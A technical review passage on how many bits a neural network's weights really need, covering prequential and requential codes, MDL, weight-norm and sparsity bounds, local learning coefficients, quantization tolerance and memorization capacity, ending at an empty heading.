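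Yang and colleagues consider the distribution T of the weights that a given training algorithm would produce if the inputs stayed the same but the labels varied. A code based on T gives short strings to networks that the algorithm often produces. They prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the expected length of the weights under this code. If training involves random choices, a bits-back argument removes the bits that only record those choices. The regret can greatly overestimate the length, because it also includes the loss from the early networks' bad predictions.

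The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could who knew only the weights, the algorithm and the inputs. Yang and colleagues note that this fails when a network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that its weights almost identify the labels. They expect it to hold in typical training, where many different sets of labels lead to the same weights, but they can't check it directly.

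That expectation is doubtful if "the same weights" means weights that match to every stored digit. Changing one label changes the gradients, so a training run with a fixed seed would usually end at slightly different weights. The labels could then be recovered from the weights, and the condition would fail for any network with a training loss above zero. The expectation is more plausible if the weights are rounded coarsely enough to remove small differences.

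Description length matters for generalisation because few networks can have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data by luck. In the simplest version of the argument, someone fixes a code before seeing n training examples. With 95% probability, the error rate of any network with an L-bit description is then at most

√((0.69·L + 3)/(2n))

higher on new data than on the training data. With 60,000 examples, this allows a gap of 7.6 percentage points for a network of 1,000 bits and 24 points for one of 10,000 bits. For 8.6 million bits, it allows any error at all. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) summarises attempts to get useful guarantees by shortening the code. Zhou and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of trained weights or stored them more coarsely, and Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks within a small subspace of the parameters. Musat derives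 a bound from the weight norm, whatever the size of the network.

Yang and colleagues derive a similar guarantee from the regret, but at 95% confidence it multiplies the regret by 40, which would make it far too loose for ordinary image classifiers. Their experiments test whether the regret tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training performance. They trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate.

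The correlation was also above 0.9 for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three of these networks had negative regret, which can't be a description length. All three had severely underfit their training data.

Part of the agreement follows from how Yang and colleagues compute the regret. They divide the training data into up to 40 growing blocks and score each block with a network that has not yet trained on it. The last block holds about an eighth of the data, and its score is the loss on those unseen examples after the network has trained on the other seven eighths. The regret is a sum of such scores minus the final training loss, and the generalisation gap in loss is the test loss minus the final training loss. The method needs no separate test set, but a high correlation between the regret and the gap is weak evidence that the regret measures the size of the network's description.

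### One bit per parameter, or eleven?

A prequential code has to specify the exact training data, including details that no model could predict. For language models, those details can take up most of the code's length. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, also object that subtracting the final loss only estimates the network's size and doesn't produce a message from which a receiver could rebuild the network.

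Their own method describes a "student" model that trains on text it generates itself. At each step, a shared random seed lets the sender and receiver generate the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student. The sender also has a stronger "teacher" model, and picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher. The sender transmits only that candidate's number, and both sides train the student on the batch.

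Suppose the student gives two possible tokens a probability of 50% each at every position, while the teacher gives them 60% and 40%. Describing one particular sequence with the student's code takes 1 bit per token. In a large batch, identifying a candidate that is typical of the teacher takes only about 0.03 bits per token, which is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If the models agree, the first candidate can be used.

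Sending a network this way could take far too long, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore computed the code length without sending anything, by sampling from the teacher and adding up the divergences. For language models with the most efficient ratio of size to training data, they found a code length of about 1 bit per parameter. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes.

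Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, reports a much higher figure for a quantity also called description length. Language models often store each weight in 16 bits, with 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the power of two) and 7 for the digits. Xu counts how often each sign, exponent and set of digits occurs across all the weights, and computes the average number of bits they would take under the best code for those frequencies. The exponents need only 2 or 3 bits because most weights are similar in size, while the digits need 6 or 7. Xu puts the total at about 10 to 12 bits per parameter.

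This calculation uses no data, so it counts digits whether or not they affect the output. The same method would give about 10.5 bits for an untrained network with random Gaussian weights, although a receiver could reproduce that network exactly from a short random seed.

| Description | Bits per parameter | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit storage | 16 | Every stored digit |
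| Xu's entropy of the stored bits | 10–12 | Every stored digit |
| Coarse rounding after training | 4 or fewer | Approximate weights, with slightly worse performance |
| Requential code of Qiu and colleagues | About 1 | A student with similar predictions but different weights |

The short codes also rely on more shared knowledge. A prequential code takes the architecture, starting weights, optimiser and random seed as given, so none of them counts towards the total.

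### What depends on the code

Grünwald warns that the same model can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another. In the extreme case, we could train a network, assign it the string 0 and start every other network's string with 1, which would give the trained network a description length of one bit. Guarantees such as the one above rule this out by requiring us to fix the code before seeing the data.

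Even a code fixed in advance can give different description lengths to networks that compute the same function. Under a Gaussian code with σ = 1 and the same rounding width for every weight, a ReLU neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 0.5 takes 1,785 fewer bits than its rescaled version with incoming weights (30, 40) and outgoing weight 0.05.

The most general choice is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data, known as the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching to another general-purpose programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, though the constant can matter for small data sets. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so any length a researcher computes is an upper limit, and it may be high only because the code was poor.

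Changing the code can also change which network looks simpler. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychology that relate a physical quantity, such as the intensity of a light, to how strong it seems. Both have two adjustable parameters, so a code that uses a fixed number of bits per parameter treats them as equally complex. When researchers generated small data sets from one formula, the other fitted them better 67% of the time, because its curve can take more shapes. Later versions of MDL therefore measure the complexity of a family of models by how many distinguishable patterns it can fit.

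### What the bits are for

The prequential code for the digits took 4,100 bits, which is an upper limit on what the network had to learn from the labels to recognise digits. Memorising 1,234 random ten-way labels also takes 4,100 bits, so the total doesn't distinguish a network that can recognise digits in new images from one that has memorised labels that are useless outside its training set.

Random labels for all 60,000 digits can hardly be compressed. Fewer than 2^m strings are shorter than m bits, so the chance that any given code saves more than 11 bits on the labels is below one in a thousand. Their prequential length would therefore be at least about 199 kilobits. A network that memorised them would have a final loss close to zero, so the regret would be about as large. By this measure, the network would contain some 50 times as much information as one that can recognise digits.

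The regret is also measured for the whole network, so it cannot be used to find which layer or weight holds the information. Noisy weights do give each weight its own description length, but a weight that takes 6 bits to describe might help to recognise a digit or to store one odd training example.

One way to tie a code length to a function is to change what the code describes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. It counts the bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, including the bits for the probe itself. A short code means that the activations make the property easy to predict, but it takes an ablation to test whether the network uses that property.

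## Can a small norm or a sparse network stand in for a short description?

No algorithm can find the shortest description of every network, but it is easy to sum a network's squared weights or count its nonzero ones. If a small norm guaranteed a short description, weight decay would already be pushing networks towards short programs. A 2026 theorem supports this idea, but experiments on small networks seem to contradict it. The results differ mostly because the theorem and the experiments allow weights to be specified with different precision.

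### The smallest norm and the shortest program

The theorem, by Musat, concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly to a context that grows by one position per step. Looping matters because a network of fixed depth cannot run a program that takes arbitrarily many steps. Every weight must be a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and lie within a fixed range. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes some function. Among all the looped transformers of any width that compute it, the smallest sum of squared weights satisfies

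(sum of squared weights)/δ² ≈ K/log₂ K,

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The same holds for the L1 norm divided by δ.

If weights are stored with a fixed precision δ, every nonzero weight has magnitude at least δ, so a network whose squared weights sum to 1,000·δ² has at most 1,000 nonzero weights. A small norm therefore guarantees a small L0.

To prove that the norm cannot be smaller, Musat turns a network into a program. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero does nothing in this architecture, so we can delete it. If N nonzero weights remain, there are at most about N neurons, and log₂ N bits are enough to identify a weight's column in its matrix. The rows and values add only a constant number of bits per weight. A list of the weights and a fixed simulator together make a program of about N·log₂ N bits. No program for the function is shorter than K bits, so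 N must be at least about K/log₂ K.

To prove that a norm this small is possible, Musat stores a program in the positions of the weights. Three entries equal to δ can be placed in a 4 by 4 matrix of zeros in 560 ways, enough to give every 9-bit string its own matrix. An 8 by 8 matrix allows 41,664 placements, so the same three weights can represent any 15-bit string.

The rest of the network reads the matrix one entry at a time. Some neurons track the current row and others the current column. On each pass through the loop, the network outputs the entry at that position and moves to the next one. A fixed set of weights then runs the program. These other parts also add to the norm, but their share of it approaches zero as the program gets longer.

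A network built this way would be very hard to interpret. The nonzero weights in the matrix are all the same size, and each one's contribution depends entirely on its position. Setting one to zero would corrupt the stored program. The theorem does not imply that every network with a nearly minimal norm looks like this, but it does not rule that out.

### How far away the limit is

For δ = 1 and a program of 1,000,000 bits, the formula gives a norm of about 50,000. The matrix in Musat's proof would have about 375,000 nonzero entries, and the neurons that read it would need up to 28,000 more weights. The number of nonzero entries in the matrix comes within a factor of two of the formula only for programs longer than about 1.6 terabytes. A construction that uses fewer weights might do so for shorter programs, but the theorem guarantees nothing about small networks.

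Musat also uses the theorem to show that, in the limit, minimising the loss plus a norm penalty compresses the data as well as the best two-part code based on program length. The penalty coefficient has to be about log₂ C/δ², where C is the length of that best code. Nobody knows C in advance, but a rough guess may be enough because the coefficient depends on C only through its logarithm.

The result applies only to the global minimum of this objective. Musat found no sign that short programs are also common among networks with random weights. If we draw the weights of wider and wider looped transformers independently from the same distribution, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost none ever output anything.

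### Circuits in place of programs

Most networks do not loop, so a better comparison for them is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the size of the smallest circuit that approximates a function to a weighted L1 norm of a residual network. In a simplified version, each weight's absolute value is multiplied by how strongly the output responds to that weight, averaged over the data:

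R = Σ |θᵢ|·‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖.

Like saliency, R avoids two faults of the plain norm. In the two-weight network, w₂ = 5 adds nothing to R, while w₁ = 1 adds about 0.41. Rescaling a ReLU neuron also leaves R unchanged.

If we delete connections at random and scale up the rest to compensate, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, however large the original network was. This estimate leaves out interactions between weights, so Jacot's theorem uses a more complicated measure based on the largest activations and on how much later layers can amplify a change.

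The theorem bounds circuit size from above and below, but the bounds are far apart. Minimising the measure guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible size, so if 1,000 gates would do, the result could have a million. The measure also depends on how smooth the function is, which is separate from how many gates it needs. Jacot suggests that the gap may be narrower for functions whose intermediate steps are smooth. The plain norm, which is not weighted by response, has no such guarantee here.

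### A counting network that norm penalties reject

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested norms and description length on a task with a known solution. The task is to read a string of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, and predict each next symbol. A network has to count to know when the string will end. They built by hand a small LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. One memory cell adds 1 for every *a* and subtracts 1 for every *b*. The network gave the right answer for every length they tested, up to 1,500 *a*s.

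They also trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, with and without L1 and L2 penalties. The best network was trained on strings with at most 21 *a*s, and they chose it by its loss on strings with 22 to 71. It first failed at 73 *a*s, where it predicted the end of the string one symbol too early. It got 77.3% of the predictable symbols in the test strings right.

Their code writes each weight as a fraction with a sign bit. It encodes the numerator and the denominator separately, each as one 1 for every binary digit, then a 0, then the digits themselves, so 2/5 takes 13 bits. A weight of 127 takes 19 bits, and a weight of 0.317, or 317/1000, takes 41. An L2 penalty reverses this order, because the squares of the two weights are 16,129 and 0.10. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 and 254 to hold its gates fully open or shut.

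Lan and colleagues varied each network's weights along two random directions and recorded the lowest value of each objective in that plane. The last column gives the test accuracy at the lowest point near the hand-built network.

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network | Accuracy near the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 | 100% |
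| Loss + L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 | 100% |
| Loss + L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 99.87% |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 100% |

Both norm penalties are lower for the trained network, even though it miscounts. The two networks predict the training strings equally well, so the trained one scores worse on description length mainly because its weights take about 2,000 more bits to describe. Using weights of 127 in the other network exaggerates the difference in L2 norm, but smaller weights would not remove it. With weights of 20, that network would leak only about two parts in a billion per step and its squared norm would be about 40 times smaller, but still some 20 times that of the trained network.

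The penalties did less harm close to the hand-built network. Under L2, accuracy at the lowest point fell by only 0.13 percentage points at all three coefficients tested. Under L1, accuracy depended on the coefficient: 100% at 0.1, 96.23% at 0.5 and zero at 1.0. Under description length, the lowest point was the hand-built network itself, but this is weak evidence. Any step in a random direction turns round numbers into fractions that take longer to describe, so almost any network with round weights would be the lowest point in its neighbourhood, whether or not it counts correctly.

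The comparison with the trained network is more informative but also not quite fair, because Lan and colleagues rounded the trained weights to fractions with denominators of up to 1,000. Coarser rounding might have shortened the description without making the predictions worse.

### Information hidden in the digits

Norms ignore precision, so a small weight can hold a lot of information. Lan and colleagues give an extreme example, a formula that packs a list of bits w₁, w₂, … into one number:

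Σ (2wᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ.

The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. A text of a million bits would also become a number below 1, so storing it in a single weight would add less to the norm than a weight of exactly 1 would. But writing that number down would take two million binary digits, while a weight of exactly 1 takes 7 bits in their code.

Musat's theorem assumes that weights have fixed precision. Each weight then has a limited number of possible values, so a network can hold more information only by having more nonzero weights, each of which adds to the norm. With unlimited precision, one weight could hold a program of any length and the theorem would fail.

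A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits, so in networks trained in practice a norm can miss several bits per weight, but not a whole corpus stored in a single weight. Lan and colleagues also concede that gradient descent would probably never reach weights precise enough to do that, and the original constructions stored such precise numbers in activations. The trained network in their experiment had a small norm but a long description because nothing in its training favoured round values.

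The theorem describes functions whose shortest programs grow without limit, but a program that counts *a*s and *b*s is very short. In a network with about a hundred weights, a few saturated gates can contribute more to the norm than everything else, so the norm can favor the wrong network without contradicting the theorem.

### When training cannot find the short network

An objective can favour the right network even if training doesn't find it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a description length for transformers that gradient descent can minimise. It extends Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight method. It encodes the weights with a mixture of Gaussians, and training adjusts the Gaussians' centres and widths along with the weights. A weight then takes few bits if it is close to a value that many other weights share, even if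 that value is far from zero.

They prove that, for a family of transformers whose layers share weights, the minimum of this objective is at most a constant number of bits above the length of the best two-part code based on program length, within the time and memory limits set by each transformer's size.

They tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They set one network's starting weights with a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights. The other networks started from random weights.

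| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss alone | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled network's description is about 3,000 times shorter, so the objective strongly favours it. But training from random weights ended far from it, at a network that did little better than guessing on longer strings. Shaw and colleagues then studied a simpler two-layer network that copies its input. Training again missed the short solution, and the mixture collapsed into a single Gaussian, whereas the hand-set solution used several narrow ones. They suggest this collapse as one possible cause of the failure.

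The description length of a trained network therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the task. Without the compiled solution for comparison, a researcher might have taken the 2.8 million bits as a sign that parity is complicated.

Lan and colleagues' fraction code is even harder to optimise, because its length jumps with every small change to a weight. In earlier work, they used an evolutionary search instead of gradients and found recurrent networks that were correct for strings of any length on the counting task and on balanced brackets. Those networks were small, and the results don't show how to find short descriptions of large ones.

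### Weights that are nearly zero

Ordinary training produces many small weights but few exact zeros. For such networks, Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, use a measure between a norm and a count of nonzero weights. It is based on the sum of |w|ᵖ for a chosen p between 0 and 1. If a matrix has one weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.001, this sum is 1.1 at p = 1 and about 4.2 at p = 1/2, and it approaches 101, the number of nonzero weights, as p approaches 0.

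| p | Sum of \|w\|ᵖ |
|---|---|
| 1 (the L1 norm) | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| Approaching 0 (the number of nonzero weights) | 101 |

Their proof splits each weight matrix into a few large entries, which it counts, and many small ones, whose combined effect it limits by their norm. The result is a guarantee on the gap between training and test performance. As p approaches 0, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most about

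√(L·S/n),

where L is the number of layers, S the number of nonzero weights and n the number of training examples. Earlier guarantees of this kind had the total number of parameters in place of S.

The guarantee is still very loose. Nong and Ledent tested it on eight-layer networks trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The formula limits the gap to 10 percentage points only if such a network has no more than about 60 nonzero weights, and they acknowledge that the guarantees are vacuous for large networks. In their experiments, the bound was much tighter than one that counts all the parameters, and it grew more slowly than that bound as they widened the layers. They also trained with a penalty based on p = 0.5, which encourages the sparsity that tightens the bound.

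Counting nonzero weights also fails to detect low rank, since a matrix with no zeros can still be the product of a single column and a single row. Nong and Ledent point out that an earlier bound based on rank gives a better result for such a matrix, and that their own bound is better for a diagonal matrix. If the weights are coarsely quantized, a network with few nonzero weights must have a short description, but a dense network can have one too.

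## What does tolerance to compression show about how much of its parameters a network needs?

A dense network has a short description if rounding its weights coarsely barely changes its predictions. A researcher can test this without designing a code by compressing the network in small steps until the loss has risen by an agreed amount. The more the network can be compressed before that point, the less of the detail in its weights it needs.

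Urdshals and colleagues ran this test on the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and come with many saved checkpoints from training. They clamped every weight to a range from −m to m, rounded it to one of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values, and chose the m that raised the loss least. If n_q = 16 and m = 0.7, the allowed values are −0.7, −0.6 and so on up to 0.7, so 0.234 becomes 0.2 and 0.9 becomes 0.7. Each rounded weight takes about log₂ n_q bits, or 4 here. Their measure of compressibility is the critical n_q, the smallest n_q that raises the loss by no more than 0.5 nats.

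That tolerance is generous. It would let the loss of Bushnaq and colleagues' 67-million-parameter model rise from 2.71 to 3.21, as if the model gave the right token a probability of one in 25 instead of one in 15. Urdshals and colleagues chose this tolerance because the loss starts to climb steeply at about that point, and other tolerances gave similar curves.

### Counting bits by volume

The classical rule assigns about ½·log₂ n bits to each parameter because n data points determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so further digits would be wasted. The rule holds for regular models but not for degenerate ones such as neural networks, whose parameters can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss.

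Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the count of parameters with the volume of low-loss parameter settings. If the settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε fill a share s of the parameter space, it takes −log₂ s bits to single them out. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent for the region around one particular solution.

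A model with two weights, each between −1 and 1, illustrates how λ behaves. If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with excess loss at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If it is w₁², they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. If it is w₁⁴, the strip has width 2ε^¼, so λ = ¼.

| Excess loss | λ | Share of settings within 0.01 | Bits | Share within 0.0001 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
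| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.79% | 7.0 | 0.0079% | 13.6 |
| w₁² | ½ | 10% | 3.3 | 1% | 6.6 |
| w₁⁴ | ¼ | 32% | 1.7 | 10% | 3.3 |
| w₁²·w₂² | ½ | 33% | 1.6 | 5.6% | 4.2 |

Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold adds 6.6·λ bits in the first three rows. The two-weight network with x₂ = 0 is an example of the second row, since only w₁ affects its loss. The last row describes a network y = w₁·w₂·x whose correct output is always 0, so either weight can take any value if the other is zero. The same tightening adds 2.6 bits there instead of 3.3, because the volume contains an extra logarithmic factor. A second number, the multiplicity m, describes this factor.

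Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code exceeds the ideal code length by

λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded term,

where this m is the multiplicity, not the clamping range. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and the classical formula returns. For a million data points, the leading term is about 20 bits for w₁² + w₂², 10 for w₁² and 5 for w₁⁴. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the first assumption a severe weakness for language.

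How much of its parameters a network needs also depends on how much data it has to describe. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 100 but a loss 0.01 nats lower. If the description length for n data points is n times the loss plus λ·ln n, the first solution has the shorter description up to about 104,000 data points, and the second does beyond that.

Two earlier measures also tried to count the parameters that matter. Effective dimension uses the curvatures h of the loss, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix of its second derivatives (the Hessian). Its usual form is

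Σ h/(h + α),

so a direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is far above α and nearly 0 if it is far below. This gives the right answer for w₁², where one direction is curved and λ is half of 1. For w₁⁴ it gives zero, because the curvature vanishes at the minimum, although describing w₁ still takes bits.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of random directions in parameter space that training needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Researchers measure it by training the network along only a few such directions and adding more until it reaches that level. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) found that 200 directions were enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90% of the performance of fine-tuning all its parameters. But this number describes a change to a pretrained network, and it has no clear relation to how many parameters that network uses.

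### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed an estimator that samples the neighbourhood of the trained weights w* with a random walk:

1. Start at w*.
2. At each step, move the weights slightly downhill on a batch of data, pull them slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
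3. Average the loss over the walk, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by nβ.

The number nβ sets how strongly the loss restrains the walk, and γ sets how strongly the walk is pulled towards w*. Without the pull, a long enough walk visits each setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·loss). For any nβ, the average of nβ·w² is then ½ when the excess loss is w², and the average of nβ·w⁴ is ¼ when the excess loss is w⁴. The estimator therefore returns 1, ½ and ¼ for the first three rows of the table.

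The pull is necessary because the walk would otherwise drift away along the free directions, but it changes the answer. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature h contributes

½·h/(h + γ/nβ)

instead of ½, which makes the estimate half the effective dimension with α = γ/nβ. For the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so α = 10. A direction with curvature 100 then contributes 0.45, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.005, although both should count as ½.

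This may partly explain why their estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they call unrealistic. The walks were also short, at 100 or 200 steps, and a single estimate for the largest model still took 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also reports this sensitivity, in LLC estimates for one trained model under different sampler settings. The estimates varied log-linearly with γ, and the paper concludes that they are comparable only if the settings stay the same. It warns that if the steps are too small, the sampler hardly moves and the estimate is close to zero.

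The best way to check LLC estimates is to use a network whose true LLC is known. *From Global to Local* (2025) does this with deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers, with up to about 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight came closest to the true values. Theory offers less help for networks with nonlinear functions, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper limits, even for that small architecture. Researchers still choose the sampler settings mostly by eye. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampler, describes plotting the loss along the sampler's walk and looking for settings that keep it stable.

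### Do less compressible models have higher LLCs?

To connect the LLC with rounding, Urdshals and colleagues compare two volumes. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume h^d. If a cell can be as large as the low-loss region, then leaving out constants and smaller terms,

log₂ n_q = (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε),

so the bits per weight should rise in proportion to the LLC.

They estimated the LLC and the critical n_q at checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. Within each model, checkpoints with higher LLCs generally needed finer rounding. After they excluded some checkpoints, linear fits to the rest had an R² of about 0.98 or more.

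Other ways of damaging the weights gave less consistent results. Models with higher LLCs tolerated less low-rank compression, although the trend levelled off late in the training of the largest model. They also tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. When the noise was the same size for every weight, the relationship was more complicated, which Urdshals and colleagues attribute to changes in the size of the weights during training. When they removed random attention heads and retrained, the resulting curves were too rugged to compare with the LLC.

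The straight lines do not quite test the formula. Urdshals and colleagues describe the fitted quantity as bits in their introduction but as n_q in their results, and the formula is linear only in log₂ n_q. If n_q rises linearly with the LLC, the number of bits rises more and more slowly. The two relationships can't be distinguished by a fit over a narrow range, because a straight line and an exponential curve between n_q = 8 and n_q = 16 never differ by more than about 6%.

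The formula also gives too few bits. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so an LLC of 700 in a model with 6.9 billion parameters would imply about a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, while even a choice between two values for each weight takes one bit per weight.

The correlation across checkpoints could also arise because the LLC and the critical n_q both rose through most of training. Plots of the critical n_q look much the same with the training step on the horizontal axis instead of the LLC, so any quantity that grew steadily during training could have fitted about as well. A stronger test would compare networks of the same size that have trained for equally long but have different LLCs.

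Part of the mismatch comes from the shape of the cells. If the excess loss is w₁² and the tolerance ε is 0.0001, the low-loss region is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.2, so it extends ten times too far along w₁, and the loss at its edge is 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. To fit the strip better, a grid would have to be coarser in the direction that doesn't change the loss. But rounding uses the same step size for every weight, and such directions usually combine many weights.

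Suppose that the loss is approximately quadratic in the weights and that only a quarter of the weights affect it, all equally. Rounding every weight can then use steps twice as wide, for the same increase in loss, as it could if all the weights mattered. This saves one bit per weight. A code that used bits only for the useful quarter would save three quarters of all the bits. Uniform rounding mainly tests the sensitive directions, so it can greatly underestimate how degenerate a network is.

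### Rounding heavily trained models

If training puts more and more information into the weights, rounding should do more damage to models that have trained for longer. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern in 465 language models. They describe the extra loss from rounding a trained model to P bits with the formula

C·(D^a/N^b)·e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Beyond some point, training on more data made the rounded model worse.

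Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that this result mostly reflects the learning rate. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding rose early and then stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens. It jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end.

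They then trained their own models with 160 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, keeping the learning rate constant until a short decay at the end of each run. All the models lost about the same amount to rounding, however much data they had been trained on. The gradually falling schedule that Kumar and colleagues used did reproduce the growth in damage with more data. With the constant rate and short decay, the damage still grew in a smaller model of 70 million parameters, but more slowly.

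Even when two models had similar validation loss before rounding, the one trained with the higher peak learning rate was damaged less. The likely reason is the curvature of the loss. In a quadratic approximation, rounding raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the curvatures. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that this sum rose sharply as the learning rate fell and closely tracked the damage from rounding. Two networks of the same size, with the same loss and the same data, can therefore differ in how well they tolerate rounding, so the damage is not a clean measure of how much they have learned.

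Tolerance can also come from how errors pass through a network. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded most weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits, which lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points. When they rounded an untrained copy in the same way, the relative error in the weights was almost identical, but the error in the final activations was 5.5 times as large as in the trained network.

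In the trained network, the new error that each block adds tends to point against the error from earlier blocks, so the two partly cancel. Two errors of length 1 add up to an error of length 1.41 if they are at right angles, but only 1 if the angle between them is 120 degrees. Chen and colleagues tested whether this cancellation matters by turning each new error in blocks 17 to 48 to a right angle with the inherited one, keeping its length. The relative error in the final activations rose 2.9-fold. Some of the network's tolerance therefore comes from a learned ability to correct small errors, so tolerance to rounding doesn't show that the rounded weights were idle.

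Although accuracy dropped only slightly, rounding changed the model's most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text.

### Bits stored per parameter

Another approach is to measure how much a network can memorise. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can do better than guessing only by memorising sequences. Encoding a sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 by guessing takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can encode it in 100 bits, the weights have stored 604 bits about it. The researchers added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of parameters.

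| Source | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, GPT-style models | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, fine-tuning all the weights of a small model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, LoRA adapters on the same model | 2.0–3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts that the model can recall flexibly | 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels, one family of transformers | 0.78 |

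The figures come from Tan, Du and Feng's *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2025), *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) and work by Morris and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity stayed at 2 bits per weight even when they rounded the weights to 8 bits, so three quarters of the bits in each rounded weight added nothing to what the model could recall.

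These numbers all depend on the conditions under which they were measured. Tan and colleagues' estimate for the small model was 3.04 bits after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, and it was still rising slowly. They also attached the same LoRA adapter to a network with random, frozen weights. The adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer could never give any token a probability above about 2%. After they added a single trainable number that multiplied all the logits, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. How much a parameter can store therefore depends heavily on the parameters around it.

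Ordinary training may also store far less in a network than its parameters can hold. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 examples of three-digit addition. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held more than 4 million bits, but they estimated that it stored about 193 bits specific to those examples, apart from whatever it had learned about addition in general.

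### Where the capacity lies

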